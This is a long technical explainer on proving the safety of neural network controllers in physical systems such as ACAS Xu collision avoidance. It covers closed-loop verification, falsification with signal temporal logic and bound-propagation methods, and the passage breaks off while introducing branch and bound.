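# Proving the safety of neural network controllers in physical systems

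## Learned controllers and what a safety proof says about them

A neural network control system is a physical system, such as an aircraft, a car or a robot, in which a neural network chooses the actions. Proving it safe means showing mathematically that it cannot get from any allowed starting state to a state its designers have declared unsafe, such as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart. Researchers describe the system's motion with equations from control theory. They reason about every case at once with methods from formal verification, which computer scientists developed to prove circuits and programs correct. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that researchers use several names for these systems, including "intelligent control systems" and "neural feedback loops".

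Physical systems with neural network controllers are cyber-physical systems, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems* as systems that join computation to physical processes, so that both determine the behaviour. In automated insulin delivery, for example, a sensor measures the patient's blood glucose with some error, an algorithm computes a dose, a pump delivers it, and the body's response changes the next reading. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, describes an analysis of two settings of such an algorithm. The analysis proved that glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours under one setting, but could not prove this for the other.

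### How a network becomes the controller

A neural network is a function built from small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) reports that much verification work concentrates on the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

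Neural networks have flown on aircraft for two decades. From 2006 into 2008, NASA test-flew a control system that included a network that adapted in flight. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions among the difficulties. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in test flights, with a pilot aboard who can take over by flipping a switch.

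Many current controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the network's weights to raise a numerical reward. A high reward in training does not guarantee good behaviour in situations the training did not cover. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a controller that was transferred from simulation to a real aircraft and intercepted virtual targets. Simulated runs ended when the aircraft reached the target, but real flights continued past that point. In three of six flights at a stationary target, the aircraft passed through the target and then manoeuvred aggressively to find it again.

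Engineers can also record what an existing controller does in many states and train a network to imitate it. This is called behaviour cloning. The existing controller is often a model-predictive one, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step and may be too slow to run on board.

The best-studied learned controller in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes seven inputs describing an encounter between its own aircraft (the ownship) and an intruder: their distance, two angles, two speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories, either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers used dynamic programming, an optimisation method for sequences of decisions, to compute a table of scores for each advisory. Even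 a thinned-out table of 120 million grid points took more than 2 gigabytes, which was too much for certified avionics, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network that approximates the table in 2.4 megabytes.

The copy is not exact. With an ordinary squared-error objective, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories in only 72 to 74 per cent of cases. An objective that penalised changes in the preferred advisory more heavily raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent. The network beat the table on most measures in simulated encounters, but what engineers had established about the table no longer held automatically for the network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed a version with 45 networks, one for each combination of previous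 advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

### The closed loop

Whatever its origin, the controller runs in a loop. A sensor measures the plant, which is the physical system under control. The network turns the measurement into an action. The plant moves under that action for a fixed period, usually with the action held constant, and then the sensor measures again. ACAS Xu goes round this loop once a second. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it as

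x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

where x(t) is the state at step t (the list of numbers that describes the plant), π is the controller, and f gives the plant's next state from the current state and the action. Plant and controller together make up the closed loop. Since each result goes back in at the next step, a small difference early in a run can shrink or grow. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, also add a disturbance to the plant's motion, such as a gust of wind, from a permitted set. One state then has many possible successors, and a safety claim has to cover all of them.

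A very small example, with a single number for its state, is enough to try the methods on:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first line describes the plant. With no control (u = 0), any offset from zero grows by a fifth at every step, like a vehicle that drifts faster the further it is from the centre of its lane. The second line describes the controller, a network with two neurons. For positive x, only the first neuron is active, and u = −x. For negative x, only the second is active, and its output, ReLU(−x), is also −x. The network therefore computes u = −x for every x. A state is safe if |x| ≤ 1.

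### Why tests and single-step checks fall short

Running a controller many times in a simulator still leaves infinitely many starting states untested, because the states are continuous. Testing on a grid does not help much. ACAS Xu has five continuous inputs for the horizontal geometry alone, so a hundred values for each would make ten billion encounters. The distances in that grid, which run up to 60,760 feet, would still be about 600 feet apart. That spacing is wider than the 500 feet of horizontal distance below which Bak and Tran count a near mid-air collision when no vertical separation remains.

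Random sampling often misses rare failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulated aircraft encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When the aircraft started with vertical separation and were losing it, the average fell to 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. A search that works backwards from collisions usually found a failure in under a minute. Chen and Sankaranarayanan mention a system in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

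One might instead check the network itself. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a well-trained network misclassify it, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) recount in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and much of network verification aims to rule them out near a given input.

Open-loop verification checks a single evaluation of the network, without the plant. A typical open-loop property for ACAS Xu requires a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property and still steer the aircraft into a collision, because the property doesn't cover how the aircraft responds to the turn or which advisory follows a second later. In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network commanded a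 turn that brought it back to that path.

A controller that is robust at every step can still be unsafe over many steps. Suppose sensor error can shift a car by at most 2 centimetres per step. If the error always pushes the same way and nothing corrects it, the car can be a metre off course after fifty steps. Whether such errors die out or accumulate depends on the physical system as much as on the network. The decisive mistake can also come long before the accident. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is approaching it too fast for braking to prevent a collision.

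Open-loop checks can be enough if someone has already proved which control actions keep the plant safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes such a method, which its inventors demonstrated on airborne collision avoidance. They first prove that any controller that keeps its actions within certain limits is safe forever, and then check that the network stays within those limits.

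### Verified, falsified, unknown

A proof has to cover every starting state, so many methods compute with whole sets of states. The exact set of states that the loop can reach is usually too hard to compute. These methods instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the exact one and may be larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, the system may still be safe, because the loop may never reach them.

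Verification tools return one of three answers. "Verified" means the tool found a proof, "falsified" means it found a concrete run that violates the specification, and "unknown" means it found neither.

A method is sound if it never reports "safe" for a system that can violate the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the system meets the specification. Akinwande and colleagues explain that, for networks in isolation, the best tools achieve both properties by splitting the problem into parts when the bounds on the network's output are too loose to decide. The tool computes tighter bounds on each part and continues until it has verified every part or found a counterexample in one. Closed loops are harder because, as Kresse and colleagues point out, exact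 reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with switching, which means that no algorithm can settle every case, however long it runs.

Bak and Tran call their method complete, and it always ends with either a real collision or a proof of safety. But the proof applies to a modified system that rounds the state before passing it to the network, so the original system may still be unsafe.

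An "unknown" verdict often results from a loose computed set, and how loose the set is varies from tool to tool. The verdict is not evidence of danger. In the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for closed-loop verification tools, Sasaki and colleagues recorded the following verdicts and computing times.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 6 s | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
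| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | falsified, 6 s | falsified, 1 s | falsified, 0.4 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown, 10 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | no result | unknown, 7 s |

In the first row, CORA returned "unknown" for a controller that the other two tools proved safe after splitting the set of starting states into 225 and 72 pieces respectively. The "more robust" controller failed where the other passed because it was checked against a tighter specification. The docking problem is still open. Simulated runs look fine, but the set CORA computes grows rapidly over time, and JuliaReach proves safety only when the range of starting speeds is halved.

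### Four meanings of "safe"

A "verified" is worth as much as the claim behind it, and people use the word "safe" for claims of quite different strength.

Most closed-loop tools prove safety only for a fixed time. In the one-number example, such a proof might show that |x(t)| stays at or below 1 for ten steps from every start with |x(0)| at most 1, but it would not cover step eleven. One of the ACAS Xu collisions takes 159 seconds to unfold, so a correct proof for the first two minutes of that encounter would have missed it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan defend the restriction on the grounds that engineers often know that a failure would show up within a certain time if at all, and that a model whose parameters vary may not be valid indefinitely.

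Proving safety for unlimited time needs another kind of argument, typically one based on a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. Kresse and colleagues compute the set of states the loop can reach at each step. They certify the controller without a time limit if one of these sets lies within the set from the step before and no state computed so far is unsafe, because the loop can then reach no new states.

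Either claim may assume that the controller receives the true state. A claim of safety under bounded noise drops this assumption. In the example, the network would receive x(t) + e(t), where the error e(t) is at most ε in size at every step, and the claim would cover every possible sequence of such errors. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors and found collisions, which remain possible with imperfect sensors because the error can be zero. A proof of safety under the same assumption, however, would not have established safety with noisy sensors. Finding how large ε can get before some run fails is a separate and harder problem.

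Safety with a stated probability tolerates some failures. Tran and colleagues mention Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a failure probability from random samples. In Bak and Tran's same-altitude simulations, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision, so the system could be described as failing in "fewer than one in 50,000" encounters even though it is unsafe by every standard stricter than a probabilistic one. The estimate also depends on how the encounters are sampled. Bak and Tran drew speeds and angles uniformly from the whole operating range and left out sensor noise. Earlier simulations of the compressed system, which included noise and drew the aircraft's movements from statistics of actual manoeuvres, gave a probability of about one in 10,000.

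## Stating the claim and trying to refute it

Someone has to state the claim in full before a tool can prove or refute it. The specification gives the plant's equations, the starting states, any disturbances or sensor errors, the time horizon and the condition that every run must meet. It also gives the control period, which is how long the plant runs under one action before the network chooses the next. If any of these is missing, two people can prove opposite things about what they think is the same controller.

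A safety condition requires the system to stay out of certain states throughout. A reach condition requires it to enter a goal region by a deadline. A reach-avoid condition requires both. In one benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a robot must avoid a square obstacle for six seconds and be in its goal region at the end.

### A specification in full

In the adaptive cruise control benchmark from the same competition, a network controls a car that is following another car, and the car in front suddenly brakes.

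| What is fixed | Value |
|---|---|
| Plant | for each car, x′ = v, v′ = a, a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where c is the commanded acceleration |
| Controller | network with five layers of 20 neurons; it receives the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 s), its own speed, the distance and the relative speed |
| Starting states | lead car at 90 to 110 m and 32 to 32.2 m/s; following car at 10 to 11 m and 30 to 30.2 m/s; neither accelerating |
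| Control period | 0.1 s |
| Disturbances | none; the lead car always brakes with c = −2 m/s² |
| Sensor errors | none |
| Horizon | 5 s, or 50 control periods |
| Condition | distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed, at every moment |

The condition is stricter than "no collision". At 30 m/s it requires a gap of 52 metres, so a car can violate it without coming close to a crash.

In another respect the specification is quite weak, because a network that always commanded c = 0 would satisfy it. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, and the lead car is initially faster. With c = 0, the equations give a gap of about 67 metres after five seconds even from the worst starting state, which is 15 metres more than the rule requires. The car would break the rule only after more than six and a half seconds. A proof for five seconds is therefore no evidence that the network brakes well, and a ten-second horizon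 would be a much better test.

### How a modelling choice changes the verdict

The single pendulum benchmark is a ball on a rod, with a network applying torque at the pivot. The rod starts 1 to 1.175 radians from the vertical, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. The network chooses a new torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. Three tools verified that the controller meets the angle requirement. The fourth, immrax, supports only networks that act continuously, so it analysed a continuous version instead. The controller failed in that version, because in a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set, the angle was still above 1 radian at 0.5 seconds.

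Both verdicts are correct because they concern different closed loops. The one-number example shows how the loops can differ. Its plant, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), describes how the continuous plant x′ = 0.182x + 0.912u changes over one time unit if u stays constant. If the network's action u = −x is held for the whole step, an offset of 1 shrinks to 0.2. If the network updates u continuously, the equation becomes x′ = −0.73x and the offset shrinks only to 0.48, because u weakens as the offset shrinks. So only the sampled loop meets the requirement "|x| ≤ 0.25 after one time unit". With a stronger controller, u = −3x, the sampled loop fails instead. Each held action overshoots and the offset grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, while the continuous loop settles quickly. Controllers on digital hardware normally work in steps, so the sampled loop is usually the one to verify.

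Disturbances raise the same problem. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses an acceleration from a permitted set. The written requirement covers every permitted choice, but some tools cannot check them all efficiently, so the rules also allow analyses in which the pilot always takes the middle option or always takes the worst one. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the tools verified the system under the middle option and found a violation under the worst.

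### Where requirements come from

Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, describe the problem from the perspective of a prospective user. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has explored using neural networks to regulate cooling towers, steer beams and align components of its largest accelerator. Control engineers there work with process engineers to specify what the system should do, for example "the temperature should stabilize around 30°C". They also work with functional safety engineers, who start from a risk analysis, to specify what must never happen, for example the temperature exceeding 60°C.

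These groups use different languages. Control engineers think in terms of convergence and stability, while verification tools require formulas in logic or sets of permitted inputs and outputs. Fink and colleagues report that misunderstandings are common. They describe a workflow from recent international standards in which a safety engineer states the high-level requirement, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and a formal methods expert encodes those limits for a tool. This often takes several rounds. The established safety standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, does not yet cover neural networks for safety functions.

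Even a simple requirement can be awkward to encode. For a cooling tower, engineers wanted to know whether the network can ever command a fan speed within a certain range. Verification tools check claims about all inputs, so the engineers had to reverse the question and have the tool try to prove that every input gives a speed outside the range. A counterexample is then the result they want, because it is an input that produces a speed within the range.

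Open-loop properties have a common file format, VNN-LIB, but closed-loop verification has no equivalent. Sasaki and colleagues still distribute their specifications as plain text, in which it is easy to make mistakes. The VerticalCAS description includes advisories to climb at 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. Judging by the other numbers, the unit should be feet per minute.

### Turning a violation into a number

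Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time. G[a,b] means "at every moment between a and b", and F[a,b] means "at some moment between a and b". With time in seconds, the 60-degree limit becomes G[0,3600](T ≤ 60). "Stabilize around 30°C" might become F[0,600] G[0,3000](|T − 30| ≤ 1), which means that from some moment in the first ten minutes, the temperature stays within one degree of 30 for fifty minutes. Someone has to choose the one-degree tolerance and both time limits, because the original sentence specifies only the 30.

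STL also assigns every run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. (The name is unfortunate, since it has nothing to do with robustness to sensor noise.) Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules:

- for a basic condition h ≥ 0, the value is h itself;
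- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger;
- G takes the smallest value over the time interval, F the largest.

For the cruise control benchmark, the robustness of a run is the smallest margin by which the distance exceeds the required one, which is about 15 metres for the idle car above. In one of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' examples, a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 119.6 has a robustness of about 0.4, and one that peaks at 120.2 has about −0.2. A pass/fail test would not distinguish the first run from one that stayed well below the limit, but its low robustness shows that it was a near miss.

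Robustness values can be misleading when a rule combines quantities in different units. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses the rule that a quadcopter with less than 30 per cent battery must stay below 3 metres. The rule's robustness is max(b − 0.3, 3 − h), where b is the battery level and h the height in metres. At 20 per cent battery and 4 metres, this gives max(−0.1, −1) = −0.1. The quadcopter is a metre too high, but the value reflects only the battery, because the formula compares metres with fractions of a charge. Some tools include measures to prevent this.

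### Searching for a failure

Falsification is the search for a run with negative robustness. In its simplest form, a program draws a starting state at random, simulates the run, computes the robustness and repeats. Millions of such runs can miss rare failures, as they did with ACAS Xu, but random simulation takes little computation and requires no knowledge of the system. Trying the corners of the starting set also helps. Sasaki and colleagues report that starting an airplane model from the highest value in every dimension exposed a violation within seven control periods.

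An input that varies over time, such as a driver's use of the throttle, has infinitely many possible signals, so the program describes each signal with a few numbers. In the speed-limit example, it uses seven numbers for the throttle over 50 seconds and three for the brake, and interpolates between them. The search then runs over these ten numbers.

Gradient search uses the slope of the robustness value to choose where to search next. Suppose the one-number example had to satisfy |x| ≤ 0.15 from step 1 onwards. Starting at x(0) = 0.5 gives x(1) = 0.1 and a robustness of 0.05, while starting at 0.6 gives x(1) = 0.12 and a robustness of 0.03. Robustness falls by 0.02 for each 0.1 added to x(0), so it should reach zero at x(0) = 0.75, and a run from 0.8 does violate the requirement. In a larger system, a program computes the slope by differentiating through the simulation.

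This works less well when the slope is misleading. Since G and "and" take a minimum, the robustness depends only on the worst moment of a run, and the slope can jump when a different moment becomes the worst. The slope may also be zero. For requirements about which gear a car is in, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that the robustness changes only in steps, so small changes to the input make no difference. Many simulators also do not provide derivatives. One way round this is to learn a simpler model of the system and search for a violation there, as in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026).

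Bayesian optimisation needs no derivatives and is designed for slow simulations. After a few runs, the program fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untried inputs and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It then simulates the input with the lowest plausible robustness, calculated as the prediction minus a multiple of the uncertainty. This rule favours inputs with low predicted robustness or high uncertainty. The program updates the model after each new simulation.

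Ghosh and colleagues noticed that the minimum and maximum operations break the smoothness that such models assume, so they fitted a separate model to each basic condition and combined the predictions. On a small test function, this found the minimum in about five rounds in all 15 attempts, whereas a single model took more than 35 rounds and failed in five of the attempts. They then tested learned controllers for a simulated robot arm and a car on a hill, with 200 simulations per search. Random testing of the arm found no failures in three of ten repetitions. For one of the car controllers, Bayesian optimisation with a single model did worse than random testing.

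Some methods also look inside the controller. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, which keeps inputs that raise a coverage measure even if they do not lower robustness.

Language models can also do the search. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave one the specification, the names of the inputs and the results of earlier runs, and asked it for the next input to try. It ranked first on 14 of 21 specifications against the tools of the 2025 competition. On six specifications, it found a violation with its first simulation in every trial. Much of this success comes from the names, because a model that reads "throttle" and "speed" can guess that full throttle will break a speed limit. A smaller model needed 25 simulations on average instead of 1.4 when the names and the specification were hidden. The method succeeded in one trial out of ten, within its limit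 of 100 simulations, on a neural network controller for a levitating magnet, where the names help little. Random search succeeded in all ten trials, after 39 simulations on average.

### Making sure the failure is real

An ordinary simulation replaces continuous motion with small steps and rounds numbers, so a run that seems to cross a limit by a tiny amount may not cross it in the exact model.

A validated simulation removes this doubt. It starts from a single state and computes a small set around the run, enlarging it at each step to cover all rounding and time-stepping errors, so the set always contains the exact run. If the whole set lies in the unsafe region at some moment, the model really does fail. If only part of it does, the result is inconclusive. The tool CORA first runs ordinary random simulations and, when one of them violates the specification, repeats that run in validated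 form. Validating one run is far easier than proving safety, because the set starts as a point and grows less.

Rounding can also make a real failure look fake. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for falsification tools in which an independent program rechecks the reported counterexamples. In an engine benchmark, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. Some tools found violations with angles just under that limit, but the angles were rounded to exactly 61.2 in the results file, so the checker rejected the inputs as invalid. Another tool, FalCAuN, samples the system only at separate moments, so it can report a false failure when an event that must eventually happen occurs between two samples.

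### Ruling out safe regions first: RampoNN

A search for failures wastes most of its effort on runs that could never fail. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses proofs to remove such runs before the search begins. The controllers are ordinary programs with branches, and the neural networks represent the plant and the specification. A program with four branches that runs ten times can follow 4¹⁰ (about a million) sequences of branches.

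RampoNN first computes the range of actions that each branch can produce. It then goes through the tree of branch sequences, bounding the robustness of all runs that share the same beginning. If the lower bound is positive, all of those runs are safe and RampoNN discards the subtree. An existing falsification tool, S-TaLiRo, searches the rest. The method depends on tight bounds, which Tsujio and colleagues get by building their networks from a special kind of polynomial. For one large model of a car engine, the computed set had about 20 times the volume estimated by random sampling. With ordinary ReLU networks of similar size, it had about 18,700 times that volume, which was too large to rule out any runs.

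Tsujio and colleagues tested RampoNN on a water tank and the car engine, for two to ten control steps and with a three-hour limit per run. S-TaLiRo by itself ran out of time without finding any of the failures that need a long sequence of steps. The ReLU version also ran out of time and found none at all. An earlier method that refines the tree without neural networks found some failures, but RampoNN found the most and was the only one to find the deeply hidden failures of the engine at ten steps. They reported a speed-up of up to 98.27 per cent.

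RampoNN also helped repair a faulty engine controller. It found a failure in the original program in 40 seconds. The repaired version had a new failure in the switch to its safety mode, which RampoNN found in about a minute. After a second repair, RampoNN ran for 17 minutes and found no failures. This result is weaker than a proof because the bounds could not settle a few sequences, and S-TaLiRo only searched those for failures. RampoNN's proofs for the rest assume a limit on how far the learned plant model strays from the real plant.

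### When the search finds nothing

A single counterexample refutes a safety claim, but failing to find one does not prove the claim, however many searches are run. The 2026 falsification competition included a steam condenser with a neural network controller, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. Khandait and colleagues list no violation from any tool, though most had ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each. One tool, Part-X, also estimates the share of inputs that cause a violation. For one of the two input formats, its upper bound on that share was zero at 95 per cent confidence. Yet FReaK, a tool that did not enter in 2026, had found a violation in all ten of its trials the year before, after 45 simulations on average, according to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison. An upper bound of zero on the share of failing inputs does not rule out a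 few isolated ones.

A search also tests only the inputs it can construct. One requirement for a car's automatic transmission is that it stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the teams could choose the form of the throttle and brake signals, random search found a violation in one trial out of ten. With signals that stay constant and then jump, it found one in every trial, after about 20 simulations.

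A random search that finds no failures still limits how common they are likely to be. If 15,000 independent runs are all safe, it is unlikely that more than about one in 5,000 runs from the same distribution fails. This calculation does not work for guided searches, because each run depends on the ones before. For their guided search, Ghosh and colleagues show that the system is safe with high probability if the lowest plausible robustness is positive for every input. But this result assumes a known limit on how sharply robustness can vary between the inputs tried, and nobody can check that limit for a black-box simulator by running more simulations.

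## Bounding what the network can output

Falsification tries inputs one at a time, whereas a proof has to bound the network's output over a whole region of inputs at once.

The open-loop problem is to determine whether a network N satisfies the property that N(x) lies in a set Y of acceptable outputs for every x in a set X of inputs. X is usually a box, which gives each input variable a lowest and a highest value. For the ACAS Xu property about an intruder directly ahead, X contains the encounters with such an intruder and Y contains all outputs that lead to a turn. A verifier searches for an x in X whose output falls outside Y. If it shows that no such x exists, it proves the property.

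### Why the problem is hard

A ReLU neuron is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. Once the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly bound its output. The difficulty is the number of combinations of states, which for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of them never occur for inputs in a given box, but no known method always finds the ones that matter quickly.

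In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that they first applied to the ACAS Xu networks. They also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. A violation is easy to check once found, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. One such problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form like "a or b or not c".

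In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark that turns 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause needs only one neuron. For the clause "a or b or not c", that neuron can be ReLU(c − a − b). It equals 1 when c is 1 and both a and b are 0, which is the only assignment that makes the clause false, and it equals 0 for every other assignment of 0s and 1s. Two more neurons per variable detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

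Some stronger lower bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They lost their support when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis and still stands.

NP-completeness describes the worst case and is a poor guide to how hard a particular controller is to verify. The standard ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 problems: four properties checked on all 45 networks and six more checked on one network each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

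### Exact methods

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical search with a solver for arithmetic. It extends the simplex method for linear constraints by first ignoring the link between each neuron's input and output, then repairing violations of that link one by one. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repairs keep failing. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, adds a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds an impossible combination of on and off choices, it records the choices that caused the conflict and skips every later case that contains them.

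Mixed-integer programming hands the whole problem to an optimiser. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and h, with l below zero and h above it. A variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, represents "off" or "on", and four linear constraints define the output r:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ hδ,  r ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The constraints force r = z when δ = 1 and r = 0 when δ = 0. The optimiser then searches for the largest and smallest possible output.

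Star sets can be used to compute the exact set of outputs. A star describes a set of points by a few variables and linear constraints on them. In the one-number example, the starting set is x = a with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1. The neurons switch at zero, so the tool splits the star into one with a ≥ 0 and one with a ≤ 0. In both, the network's action is u = −a, and the next state is 1.2a − a = 0.2a. The two stars cover 0 to 0.2 and −0.2 to 0, so the exact set of next states is [−0.2, 0.2]. The result is exact because the tool writes both x and u in terms of a, which preserves the relationship between them.

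Each neuron that is on for some inputs in the box and off for others can double the number of stars, and it adds a yes/no variable to a mixed-integer program. Neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the box add almost no computation.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest alternative is to carry a lowest and a highest value through every operation. For x in [−1, 1], one step of the example goes like this:

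- ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x).
- u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) lies in [−1, 1].
- 1.2x lies in [−1.2, 1.2].
- The next state, 1.2x + u, lies in [−2.2, 2.2].

The bound is sound, but it is eleven times as wide as the exact set and too loose to prove even that the state stays within 1.

The range for u is exact, but the last addition still overestimates the result, so a perfect bound on the network alone would not help. The sum can reach 2.2 only if the plant's term is 1.2, which requires x = 1, and the network's action is 1, which requires x = −1. Interval arithmetic adds the two extremes because it does not track the dependence of u on x. This is a particular problem in a feedback loop, because the controller's purpose is to push against the state and the error compounds over repeated steps.

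Splitting the input range into pieces tightens the interval bounds, but slowly. On [0, 1], the interval bounds on the next state are [−1, 1.2], although the true range is [0, 0.2]. Proving with intervals that the next state stays within 0.25 requires splitting the input range into 40 equal pieces.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. Li and colleagues give the rule that the verifier α,β-CROWN uses for a ReLU whose input z lies between l and h:

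- if h ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0;
- if l ≥ 0, the output is exactly z;
- if l < 0 < h, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the curve.

The tool then works backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with a positive weight by its upper line and each ReLU with a negative weight by its lower line. For a lower bound, it swaps the two. The result is linear in the inputs of those neurons, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The tool substitutes these sums and repeats the replacement, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs are left. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, so the tool gets the upper bound by inserting the highest value of every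 input with a positive coefficient and the lowest value of every other input.

In the example, the next state is

x(1) = 1.2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and both neurons receive inputs between −1 and 1. The upper line is then 0.5z + 0.5. With a lower slope of 0.5, the lower line is 0.5z. This gives

x(1) ≤ 1.2x − 0.5x + (−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.2x + 0.5 ≤ 0.7

x(1) ≥ 1.2x − (0.5x + 0.5) − 0.5x = 0.2x − 0.5 ≥ −0.7

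The bound [−0.7, 0.7] proves that the state stays within 1 after one step. The terms in x partly cancel before numbers are substituted. Interval arithmetic misses this cancellation because it substitutes numbers first.

α,β-CROWN can bound the plant's next state directly because it accepts any "computation graph", meaning a function built from elementary operations. A user can therefore attach the plant's equations to the network and bound the two as a single function.

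In a deeper network, the lines for each neuron depend on l and h, the range of that neuron's input. Li and colleagues describe the simplest way to get a tight range, which is to run the same backward calculation with that neuron as the output. One pass takes about as much computation as computing a gradient in training.

The tools CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which keep the connection in a similar way by representing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. The usual rule encloses a ReLU between two parallel lines, so it also gives [−0.7, 0.7] here.

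### Choosing the slopes

The lower slope α can be chosen freely, and the choice changes the upper bound, which in the example is (0.7 − α)x + 0.5.

| Lower slope α | Upper bound on x(1) as a line | Largest value for x in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7x + 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2x + 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.3x + 0.5 | 0.8 |

The lower bounds are the same with the sign reversed. The tool cannot prove that the state stays within 1 with slope 0, but it can with any of the other slopes. The original CROWN method picks slopes by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN improves them by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop at any time and still have a sound result.

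In the example, no slope for the lower line gives an upper bound below 0.5. At x = 0, the upper line for ReLU(−x) is at 0.5 while the true output is 0, and changing the lower line does not move the upper one. The mixed-integer program's best upper bound is also 0.5 if δ may take fractional values. To get a tighter bound, the tool has to split the problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

This repeated splitting is called branch and bound. The tool cuts a box in two whenever the bounds on it are inconclusive.

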